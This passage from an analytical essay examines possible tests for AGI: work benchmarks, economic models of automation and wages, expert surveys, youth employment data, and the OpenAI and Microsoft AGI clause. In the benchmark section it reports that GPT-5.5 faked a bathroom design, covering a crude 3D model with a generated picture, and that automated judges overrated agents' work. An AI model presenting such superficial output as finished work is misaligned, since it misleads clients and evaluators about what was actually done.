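Better models account for only part of the rise. In the first round, according to Brand and Burnham, agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July they had up to 24 hours and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. A separate "critic" agent also inspected each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety found the critic useful because agents tend to overrate their own output.

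Agents overrate other agents' output too. The Center built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models, where it matched the human verdicts. It then gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9%, almost three times the rate human evaluators gave. One bathroom design shows how this can happen. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the finished room, but it had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D file in the right program to notice. AI judges' scores for paid work therefore deserve some suspicion, at least when the work is visual.

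### Why the scores were so far apart

Most of the difference comes from the kind of work. GDPval consists largely of research and writing tasks that end in a document or spreadsheet. The Remote Labor Index is weighted heavily towards multimedia, because its evaluators had to be able to judge the result by looking or listening. Language models were much better at text than at operating a 3D design program. Mazeika and colleagues similarly thought GDPval showed AI near human level on kinds of task that many professions share, such as writing and web search, but gave little evidence of whether AI could finish whole projects.

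The graders also answered different questions. GDPval graders judged which of two pieces of work was better, so a quotation could win even if no manager would send it. Remote Labor Index evaluators judged whether a client would accept the work.

In the July results, models succeeded about as often on Remote Labor Index projects that took people a long time as on short ones. This is evidence against project length as an explanation for the low scores on freelance work, which Brand and Burnham had cited as one reason. Models could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

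The gap between scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index has not closed. It was 45 percentage points in October 2025 and about 70 the following February, when the scores were 74% and 4%. In July, Fable 5 scored 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index, still 58 points below the February GDPval score. Remote Labor Index scores have risen much faster in relative terms, but from a very low starting point.

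Newer benchmarks have widened the range of scores. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reject sampling the whole economy and test only fields where they expect the most advanced AI to earn the most, such as chip design, quantitative trading and biology. The best model scored 12% in November 2026. An economy in which AI does 12% of the work would look nothing like one in which it does 74%, so none of these percentages can be read as the share of paid work that AI can do, only as a share of the tasks chosen for each test.

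### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI has also measured its agents on requests that its own researchers make during their working day. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the agents complete these requests without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Because the researchers depend on the results, this is evidence of use as well as a trial.

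This result is weaker evidence of ability than it looks. Nobody did the same tasks in parallel, so the human baseline is only an estimate of how long a person would have taken. The researchers also chose which tasks to delegate. As they learn what agents do well, they will presumably delegate more of it, which can raise the success rate without any change in the model. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot separate this effect from improvements in the model. Success also varied widely by task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

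An earlier report from September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), describes how the company scored such tasks at the time: an AI classifier judged them, and OpenAI excluded those with uncertain outcomes. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, and people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

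By November the researchers were divided about how long that would last. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that interviewees complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgement. OpenAI had sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and the interviewees credited humans with them. But they also said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would survive. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI itself as saying that humans are "still central to AI development".

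Anthropic has reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" here means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and some of the ratings came from Claude itself. This figure measures something different from OpenAI's 46%.

### What a job adds to its tasks

Each GDPval request spells out what needs doing, which a bookkeeper at work would have to figure out. When Patwardhan and colleagues left out some of the context, the models did worse. Brand and Burnham note that in all the tasks they reviewed, the model gets a single fixed prompt, can't ask what the client meant, and has none of the company policies or strategy that an employee has to keep in mind.

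The trials also do not test memory over months, as a long hiring trial would. Each task starts afresh, so a shortcut the AI takes in one task never causes problems in a later one. The Remote Labor Index excluded work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's ranking in search engines.

GDPval also leaves out tasks that involve communication between individuals, and the Remote Labor Index dropped projects that required human interaction. Yet professionals who use AI for themselves seem to stay involved in the work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists who use ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed greater expertise.

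Responsibility for mistakes also differs between trials and ordinary work. When GPT-5.5 faked its bathroom picture, the evaluators noticed and recorded a failure. A freelancer who did the same could lose the client and get a bad review, and an accountant who invented figures could lose the right to practise. An employer using the model would need someone to catch such errors and someone to take responsibility for any that were missed.

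Neither benchmark includes physical work, which affects mostly digital occupations as well as jobs like plumbing and nursing. GDPval accepted an occupation if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, so it may leave up to 40% of the work in a listed occupation untested.

### From a pass rate to a hiring decision

An AI that passes 74% of day-long tasks would have about a 0.2% chance of passing all 20 in a working month (0.74^20), if the results were independent. Requiring a perfect month would be far too harsh a standard for the kind of one-to-three-month hiring trial that Benjamin Mann proposed, because employers forgive mistakes, and losing a GDPval comparison only means that a grader preferred the expert's version.

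How the failures are distributed matters more. Imagine 100 equally paid jobs with 50 tasks in each.

| Where the AI fails | Tasks passed overall | Jobs it can do completely |
|---|---|---|
| Every task in 26 jobs, none in the others | 74% | 74 |
| 13 tasks in every job | 74% | 0 |

An AI with the first pattern would easily pass Mann's test for half of his basket of jobs, while one with the second might not get a single offer. GDPval's average does not show which pattern an AI has, and its results for single occupations are unreliable because the human graders worked on only five tasks in each. An AI that passes 74% of the time would pass all five by luck in more than one occupation out of five.

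In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) used over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers to study AI on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks. They found that AI's abilities mostly improve gradually and broadly, and seldom jump in one narrow area. This seems closer to the second row of the table, in which every job keeps some tasks that the AI can't do, although the researchers did not set out to test whole jobs.

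A hiring trial would also be easier to pass than a benchmark in one respect, because the employer can correct the worker. OpenAI's agents needed help with many of the longer tasks they completed, as most new employees do in their first month. An AI that fails on a single attempt may do well enough when a supervisor responds to its messages.

So a high pass rate on separate tasks is only modest evidence that an AI would be hired, while a low pass rate on complete projects is better evidence that it would not be. A freelance designer whose clients accepted one commission in six would soon have no clients. The exception would be an AI whose successes all fell in one speciality, because it could take only that kind of work.

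### What the AI's work costs

The price of an attempt says little by itself, because someone has to check the result and pay a person when the AI fails. Let C be the cost of the AI's attempt, R the cost of checking it, H the human's price, and p the chance that the work is acceptable. Trying the AI first saves money if

C + R < p × H.

For a seven-hour GDPval task with p at 74%, the AI's attempt and the check together must cost less than about 5.2 hours of the expert's pay to save money. If checking takes an hour, the expert's expected time falls from seven hours to 2.8. Patwardhan and colleagues concluded from their analysis that arrangements of this kind could save both time and money. The calculation assumes that the checker spots every bad piece of work, which overstates the savings, and that work is unusable whenever it loses to the expert's version, which understates them.

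The margin is much narrower on the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety capped spending at $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose developer charges more for the same amount of text. The last column below shows p × H, with H set to the average human price of $633.

| Model | Spending cap | Projects passed | Cost per accepted project, if every attempt reaches the cap | Most an attempt and its check can cost before the client loses money |
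|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $50 | 6.3% | $800 | $40 |
| Opus 4.8 | $50 | 8.3% | $600 | $53 |
| Fable 5 | $150 | 15.8% | $950 | $100 |

The caps were high enough that most attempts probably cost less, so the fourth column is an upper limit. The figures also treat cheap and expensive projects as equally likely to succeed. Even so, a client who tried Fable 5 on every project would lose money unless the average attempt, including checking, cost less than $100. A client who could tell in advance which projects suited the AI would do far better.

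Mazeika and colleagues measure savings by what they call autoflation, the percentage by which the cost of the whole bundle of projects falls when each is done by the cheapest method that works. The formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts. If ten projects cost $600 each without AI, and an AI that costs $100 per attempt can complete one of them, the cost of the bundle falls from $6,000 to $5,500, and autoflation is 8.3%. But a client who didn't know which project the AI could complete, and so tried it on all ten, would pay $6,400.

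OpenAI uses the agents in addition to its employees. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 a day. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models, so these sums overstate its costs. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. The typical respondent therefore valued the agents highly but still wanted to keep more than half of their colleagues.

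## The replacement of all human workers

A much stronger test than a hiring trial would count AGI as present only when machines have replaced people in all, or nearly all, jobs. It measures AI's actual effect on employment, so no developer could pass it by tuning a model to a benchmark.

Published definitions of AGI tend to require that machines be able to replace all human workers, without requiring that they actually do so. Nilsson softened his wording from machines performing jobs to machines being able to perform them. *What Will Remain for People to Do*, an economics paper about work after AGI, uses the term for machines "able to perform all economically useful tasks more productively than human beings". In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) writes that AGI "makes it feasible to perform all economically valuable work using compute", meaning computing power, but warns that automating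 work may be impractical even when it is feasible. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of AI researchers, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues defined "full automation of labor" as the point "when all occupations are fully automatable", although the phrase itself sounds more like an outcome. They told respondents: "Think feasibility, not adoption."

The research organisation METR writes that AGI "may or may not depress wages or cause mass unemployment". If AGI were defined by the loss of jobs, it would be contradictory to say that it may not cause mass unemployment.

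The test could also give a false positive. RethinkX's *Myth*, an essay from a technology think tank, predicts that by the 2040s machines will beat people on both quality and price at almost any task, even if no machine ever has general intelligence. If that is right, many narrow systems, like the thousand separate programs that would pass Nilsson's test, could together replace all human workers.

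### Four outcomes that sound alike

People who talk about AI "taking all the jobs" may have any of four outcomes in mind.

| Outcome | What it would mean for bookkeepers | Could people still have jobs? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every job | Some AI could keep any firm's books | Yes, all of them |
| Machines do every job (full automation) | Machines keep all the books, and the same has happened in every other trade | Only in posts that produce nothing |
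| Zero employment | No bookkeeper, or anyone else, has a paid job | No |
| Labour share near zero | All wages together make up a tiny part of national income | Yes, all of them |

Full automation and zero employment usually coincide, but a government could keep people employed by paying them to fill posts that nobody needed. Employment could also reach zero without full automation, if everyone lived comfortably on dividends from AI companies and no longer wanted to work.

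The labour share is an even less direct measure of how many people have jobs. If national income rose from $100 to $10,000 per person while everyone kept their job and wages stayed at $60 per person, the labour share would fall from 60% to 0.6%.

### From better at everything to no one at work

"AI outperforms people at everything, so no one will have a job" sounds like a single step. It needs at least four more premises:

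- AI is cheaper than people at every task, as well as better.
- There is enough computing power, and there are enough robots, to do all the work.
- People will not work for whatever their labour is still worth.
- No law or customer insists on having a person.

An AI system that does a job better than people may still cost more than they do. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts, uses a definition of AGI that allows the system to cost up to five times as much as equivalent human labour. Few employers would replace their staff at that price. Restrepo's definition requires only that the computing needed for each kind of work be finite, so the cost could be enormous.

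Whether a machine is cheaper than a person also depends on the person's wage. A machine bookkeeper that costs $5 an hour is cheaper than a person who earns $30, but not one who would accept $4. If machines became cheaper than people at today's wages, wages could fall until some people were worth hiring again. How far they would have to fall depends on how scarce computing power is.

### A bookkeeper's wage when AI is better at everything

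Economists who expect people to keep working usually cite comparative advantage. Whoever gives up the least by doing a task has a comparative advantage in it, even if someone else does it better. Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 100 units of research or 20 units of bookkeeping, and a person can produce one unit of either. The AI is far better at both, but it gives up five units of research for each unit of bookkeeping, while the person gives up only one.

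A company has 10 AI-hours and 20 human hours available, and needs 20 units of bookkeeping.

| Who keeps the books | AI-hours left for research | Research produced |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 1,000 |
| AI, while people do research | 9 | 920 |
| AI, while people do nothing | 9 | 900 |

The company does best when people keep the books, although the AI could finish them in an hour.

The human wage depends on the price of an AI-hour, P. A person's hour of bookkeeping saves the company three minutes of AI time, so the company would pay at most P/20 for it. If there are more people than bookkeeping needs, some will have to do research, where an hour is worth only P/100, and competition will lower everyone's wage to that level.

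Now suppose a person needs $40 a day to live and works eight hours, and take the more generous wage of P/20.

| Price of an AI-hour | Highest hourly wage | Pay for the day |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $10 | $80 |
| $100 | $5 | $40 |
| $20 | $1 | $8 |

Below $100 per AI-hour, the bookkeeper cannot live on the wage. The bookkeeper's comparative advantage is the same in all three rows, but it guarantees only that an hour of human work has some value, not that it pays a living wage.

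While computing power is scarce, every hour of it has valuable uses, so its price, P, stays high. New data centres lower P, but they may also make food and housing cheaper, so the danger to workers comes when P falls faster than the cost of living. Better AI does not always lower wages. If an AI did twice as much research in an hour and the price of research did not fall, the AI would rent for more, and it would be worth paying a person more to do the bookkeeping in its place.

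The example leaves out the time the AI would spend managing people. If the AI has to spend one minute explaining the task and checking the entries, an hour of human work saves it two minutes instead of three, and the highest wage the company would pay falls by a third. If it has to spend three minutes, the company has no reason to hire anyone at any wage. This management time seems a more serious threat to human employment than the AI's superior skill, and the threat grows as the AI gets faster, because each hour of human work then saves less of the AI's time.

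Whether people would accept very low pay depends partly on policy. Someone with a pension or a basic income might do bookkeeping for $1 an hour, or might prefer to stay at home. A minimum wage above P/20 would eliminate the job.

### Restrepo's model of work after AGI

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, asks what happens to jobs in the long run if AGI exists and the supply of computing power keeps growing. In his model, the amount of any kind of work that gets done is

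X = L + Q/α,

where L is the human labour on it, Q is the computing power on it, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human labour. Before AGI, α is infinite for some kinds of work, because no amount of computing will do them. AGI means that α is finite for every kind, including physical work, for which Q also covers the energy that machines use.

Restrepo then divides work by whether the economy can keep growing without more of it. Output cannot grow indefinitely unless *bottleneck* work also grows or becomes infinitely valuable. His possible examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. The economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of *supplementary* work, without the price of that work rising without limit. Hospitality, the arts and academic economics might belong here. In the July 2025 draft, Restrepo called this "accessory" work.

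He proves that computers eventually take part in all bottleneck work, a result that is compatible with comparative advantage. Suppose that bookkeeping is a bottleneck, that only people do it, and that AI does only research. As computing power keeps doubling, research grows with it, but bookkeeping does not, because the number of people has not changed. The shortage of bookkeeping holds back the whole economy, and the price of bookkeeping rises until it is profitable to move some AI over from research. People still have a comparative advantage in bookkeeping and may go on doing it, but AI now does some of it too. Similarly, in textbook trade theory, a very large country that trades with a very small one may produce both goods.

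"People still hold jobs," Restrepo wrote in the draft. Some work alongside AI on bottlenecks and earn the value of the computing they save, like the bookkeeper at P/20. Others do supplementary work that nobody has bothered to automate. The second group earns less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise someone would automate their work.

The labour share nevertheless tends to zero. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, long-run output is

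Y = A × (Q + H),

where Q is now the economy's total computing power, H is all human labour expressed as the computing power needed to replace it, and A is the output from one unit of computing. Total wages are A × H, so the labour share is H / (Q + H). If H is 100 and does not change, then:

| Computing power, Q | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200A | 100A | 50% |
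| 900 | 1,000A | 100A | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000A | 100A | 1% |

With A constant, as it is in the long run, nobody loses a job or takes a pay cut between the top row and the bottom one, and the economy grows fifty-fold without their help. The chapter's title refers to the idea that hardly anyone in Restrepo's AGI world would notice if half of us stopped working, whereas today the economy would collapse.

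The bottom row may be a long way off. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and a 2023 estimate of 10^21 for all the world's computers. With eight billion people, computing power would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8-million-fold from that level before the labour share fell to half under his formula. The brain estimates are very rough, though, and the share will fall sooner if AI needs much less computing than a brain does for the same job.

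Restrepo also shows that if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, total wages after AGI would be at least as high as before. If total wages fell, a group of workers could set up a zone without AGI, produce what they used to, and earn more. Some individual workers could still earn much less than before.

The survival of jobs is partly built into the model, which assumes that everyone who can work does so at whatever wage the market sets. It includes no minimum wage, no cost of supervising people and no minimum income that workers need to live on. The model therefore shows that human labour keeps some value after AGI, but not that employers would bother to hire people or that people would accept the pay.

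Its account of the transition matters more for a test of AGI. If computing power is the scarce resource, machines take over work gradually, long after they first become able to do it, and a test based on lost jobs could miss AGI for years. If computing power is plentiful and know-how is scarce, employers automate each task as soon as someone works out how. In that case, workers' wages drop as soon as their last remaining task is automated.

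### Korinek's gloomier view of wages

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, expects AGI to be much worse for workers. In his account, wages depend on what is scarce. For most of history, land was scarce and labour was cheap. During the industrial revolution, the number of machines grew faster than the number of people, so labour became the scarce resource and wages rose. If companies can produce more labour by building servers and robots, he argues, competition will push a worker's wage down to the cost of the machine that can do the same job.

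Wages might fall late and suddenly. In a simulation by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first because automation makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. They collapse once machines do roughly four-fifths of all tasks, although the threshold depends on the assumptions. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes another of Korinek's models, in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse unless governments redistribute income.

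Restrepo and Korinek both expect the labour share to shrink drastically. They disagree about whether workers as a group would earn less than they do now, and the answer depends largely on what else is scarce. Restrepo's zone without AGI needs land and energy, and has to bid for them against data centres. Korinek thinks wages could well fall faster than the price of energy, which would make food harder to afford, since growing it takes a lot of energy. Restrepo accepts that his argument about wages fails in this case. He replies that AGI would help to expand the supply of energy and land, and that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. Workers who rent land rather than own it could still be worse off, because this total can rise while wages fall.

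Korinek also rejects the idea that some economic law makes new technology create new jobs. He says new technology did so for two centuries because people were the bottleneck. Autor and Thompson (2026) leave the question open in *Beyond Job Displacement*. They describe one future in which people move into new kinds of work that are hard to imagine today, and another in which human expertise is "stripped of economic value".

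### Jobs reserved for people

People may keep some jobs regardless of what machines can do. Grace and colleagues told their respondents to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service. A country can also require by law that legislators and judges be human. A test that required zero employment would therefore not be met while any such job remained. Its supporters need a threshold, such as 95% of today's jobs, and a rule for jobs that exist only because the law requires a person.

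Customers' preferences are harder to deal with because they could affect much more of the economy. Restrepo argues that enough computing could make up for a missing "human touch". He imagines an AI therapist that knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is always available, and doubts that many people would insist on a human instead. This is fairly persuasive for medicine, where patients mainly want to get better, but less so for a wedding singer or a priest. If the customer wants a person, no amount of computing will supply one, and α stays infinite.

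A test based on replacing all human workers would partly measure consumers' tastes, because the labour share might never approach zero if people keep spending a fixed proportion of their income on human services. Suppose a household's income rises from $100 to $10,000. If it always spends 10% on human performers, carers and waiters, their pay rises from $10 to $1,000, growing as fast as the economy. If it always spends $10, their share falls to 0.1%. Restrepo's suggestion that hospitality is supplementary work assumes that spending on it will behave more like the second case, but nobody knows how such tastes will develop among people a hundred times richer.

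### What experts expected

The best-known survey on full automation dates from October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, questioned 2,778 AI researchers. One group estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and another estimated the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

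The 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is strange, because an occupation consists of tasks. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also produced gaps of more than sixty years. Grace and colleagues could not explain the difference. Respondents asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made them more cautious. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues also suggested that some of these AI researchers took "full automation of labor" to require that employers adopt the machines, although the definition in the question required only that machines be able to do the work.

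No newer round has replaced the 2023 survey. In July 2025, Katja Grace replied to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026) still relied on the 2023 figures.

A more recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), leaves out physical work. It reports answers from April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a commercial system had to beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050.

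Karger and colleagues distinguished more clearly between AI's abilities and its effect on employment. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked 69 economists, along with AI experts, professional-standard forecasters and members of the public, to imagine that by 2030 AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks and did them as cheaply and reliably as people do today. In this scenario, robots could help in any home or factory. The economists' median forecast was that 55% of American adults would still be in the labour force in 2050, compared with 62% now. The economists attributed about half of the fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI, and most of the rest to other causes such as an ageing population.

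These economists evidently did not think that machines able to do most work would leave most people without jobs. They may have been too complacent, and because they gave the scenario only a 14% chance, few had much reason to think it through. The 55% in the labour force would also include people looking for work, so not all of them would have jobs. But Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. A test that makes job losses part of the meaning of AGI would settle that disagreement by definition.

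### What has happened to jobs so far

American payroll records show no general replacement of workers, but they show a growing problem for young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of firms that use the payroll company ADP, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could affect. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

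For workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other occupations (0.89/1.10 is 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do their tasks rather than to help with them.

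This pattern does not establish that AI is replacing beginners, though one might expect to see it if AI were. The divergence began partly before ChatGPT, shrinks after adjusting for the education that occupations require, and is weaker in national surveys than in the ADP data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive. Karger and colleagues cite a Danish study that found a similar decline among young workers but no strong link between the decline and whether their employers had adopted generative AI.

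The pattern also appears outside ADP's clients. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites other studies that found similar effects, beginning in 2022, on the hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the US and the UK.

The US unemployment rate stayed below 5% from late 2022 to late 2025, which is very far from mass replacement. However, the unemployment rate would be an unreliable test of AGI because it could give both false positives and false negatives.

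Unemployment can rise for reasons unrelated to AI. In April 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic pushed the American rate above 14%.

The unemployment rate can stay low after AGI arrives if the system is unreleased or too expensive to use. It can also stay low despite widespread job losses, because it counts people without jobs as unemployed only if they are looking for work. In a group of 1,000 adults, if 576 have jobs and 24 are looking for one, unemployment is 4.0%. If half of the workers then lose their jobs and give up looking, and half of the job-seekers give up too, 288 people have jobs and 12 are looking, so unemployment is still 4.0%.

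Counting the people in work would catch that change but miss a collapse in pay, because official statistics would classify a bookkeeper who earned $1 an hour as employed. Korinek points out that when demand for labour falls and most people still need to work, the effect eventually falls mainly on wages, and the number of jobs largely recovers. The hiring figures for young Americans look different so far, since employment has adjusted and base pay has not, but they cover less than four years.

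## Profits and billion-dollar companies as thresholds

A company's profit is easier to check than what happens to every worker in a country, because accountants already calculate it and auditors review it. Several people have proposed tests for AGI based on how much money an AI makes or could make, with thresholds from $1 million in online retail to $100 billion for a laboratory's investors. A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly included the largest of these sums, so for several years the two companies' rights and payments depended on whether AGI existed.

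### The agreement of 2019

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and wanted outside money without giving outsiders a claim on AGI. In August 2018 its co-founder Sam Altman sent Elon Musk a term sheet for a planned for-profit arm. The term sheet opened with a warning, quoted in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), that investors should think of their money as a kind of donation, since it might be difficult to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world."

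When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, it capped investors' returns. The first investors could make at most 100 times what they had put in, according to Fortune (2019), and any profit above that would go to the nonprofit.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July and became its preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI got money and computing power, and the deal excluded AGI. Greg Brockman told Fortune that OpenAI could also decline to license a particular technology if doing so would conflict with its mission.

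The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit over whether OpenAI had abandoned its founding mission. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the 36-page contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is as vague as the Charter's and differs only in changing "systems" to "a system". The singular would make it harder to count a thousand narrow programs as AGI, although someone could presumably argue that together they form one system.

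According to VentureBeat, OpenAI said the six directors of its nonprofit would determine when it had "attained AGI", and Microsoft's licences would not cover the result. The directors owed their duty to the nonprofit, not to investors. By declaring AGI, they could keep OpenAI's most valuable technology from Microsoft, so Microsoft had reason to fear an early declaration. OpenAI had a practical reason to delay one, because it trained all its models on Microsoft's computers.

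### Where the $100 billion came from

By early 2023 Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI. Neither company has published the agreement they made that year, so outsiders know its AGI terms only from the press. The Information reported in December 2024 on documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes the main passage, which says OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. The documents put those profits at about $100 billion.

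Wired reported in 2025 that the contract called this "sufficient AGI", and that Microsoft had to agree before OpenAI could claim to have reached it. Reports differ on how this condition related to the old one. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, a system must both outperform humans at most valuable work and generate the required profits. Wired reported that the board could still declare AGI in the Charter's sense on its own. If Wired was right, the profit condition gave Microsoft much less protection than The Decoder's account implies.

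The sum came from the caps on investors' returns. If investor i puts in Iᵢ and may receive at most mᵢ times that amount, the most that OpenAI could ever owe its investors is

T = m₁I₁ + m₂I₂ + … + mₙIₙ.

Microsoft probably accounted for most of T. Its planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion, about seven times the $13 billion it had invested, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). If Microsoft's return was also capped at seven times its investment, and its negotiators had secured a cap of ten times instead, T would have been $39 billion higher. OpenAI's software would then have needed to be able to earn $39 billion more to count as AGI.

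The $100 billion threshold therefore measures something like a debt. The investment was not a loan, since OpenAI had no obligation to make a profit and had told investors that it might never make one. The threshold makes good sense as a contract term, because it ends Microsoft's rights once OpenAI could pay Microsoft everything it was due. But nobody chose $100 billion as the profit that separates more intelligent systems from less intelligent ones.

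It is unclear whose profits the figure describes. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft would get nearly half of OpenAI's returns until Microsoft reached its cap. At exactly half, OpenAI would have to make $184 billion for Microsoft to collect $92 billion. A system able to earn $100 billion for OpenAI would then fall well short of earning $100 billion for its investors.

### Able to earn, or having earned

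The contract's reported wording concerns systems that have "the ability to generate" profits. Many headlines described a company that has made $100 billion, which is a different test. The contract's wording is about ability, the lowest rung on the ladder of claims about AI, while money that customers have paid is evidence of use, two rungs higher.

The two readings would have led to dates for AGI many years apart. OpenAI was losing money when The Information's report appeared and did not expect a yearly profit until 2029, so it could hardly have passed a test based on its accounts before the 2030s. Under the ability reading, it could have argued that it had reached AGI as soon as it had a strong model and a persuasive profit forecast.

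Such a forecast needs assumptions about prices, customers, computing costs and competitors, and OpenAI and Microsoft had opposing incentives over how optimistic those assumptions should be. An accountant can audit last year's profit but not what a system would have earned if its owner had sold it differently. If Wired described it correctly, Microsoft's right to refuse its agreement probably mattered more than the profit figure.

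### The expert panel and the end of the clause

The companies replaced these terms on 28 October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that it would still be the one to declare AGI, but that an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models made after AGI. It could also pursue AGI itself.

A verified declaration of AGI would still have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, Microsoft's exclusive rights, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise run through 2030. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* put the revenue share at roughly 20%. On yearly sales of $20 billion, that would be $4 billion, which would give OpenAI a strong reason to recognize AGI early and Microsoft a strong reason to delay. A panel with no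 stake in the payments was an obvious remedy, but Transformer found it unclear how the panel would work or what definition of AGI it would use.

The same restructuring removed the basis for the $100 billion figure. According to OpenAI, investors in its company now all own the same ordinary stock, whose value can rise without limit. No one was owed a "maximum" profit any longer. If the 2023 wording survived, the companies would have needed to set the sum another way, and they may have done so. In February 2026 they stated jointly that the contractual definition of AGI "remains the same", as Willison records, but they did not publish the definition.

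Microsoft's return shows that a large gain for investors had little to do with AGI. In October 2025 its stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion, well above the $92 billion it had hoped for. A Microsoft executive testified that the company had recognised only $9.5 billion in revenue by that September (Field and Lopatto, 2026). Most of the gain was in the stake's market value, which depended on what investors expected OpenAI to earn later.

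On 27 April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI changed the deal again. OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft kept its licence through 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison, Directions on Microsoft (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* all interpreted the new wording as ending the AGI clause. That seems right, since both the payments and the licence now end on fixed dates.

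OpenAI and Microsoft both wanted clearer financial terms and more freedom to deal with others, according to Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026). OpenAI could now sell its products through any cloud provider, which mattered because Amazon had said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue, and OpenAI could no longer end its own payments to Microsoft by declaring AGI.

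| Terms | Public evidence | Who could declare AGI | Who could object | What Microsoft stood to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The contract, and OpenAI's statements about its board | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Nobody, as far as outsiders know | Any right to AGI |
| 2023, "sufficient AGI" | Press reports | OpenAI | Microsoft | Rights to later technology, though reports differ on the details |
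| October 2025 | The companies' announcement | OpenAI | An independent panel | Revenue share, exclusive rights and research access |
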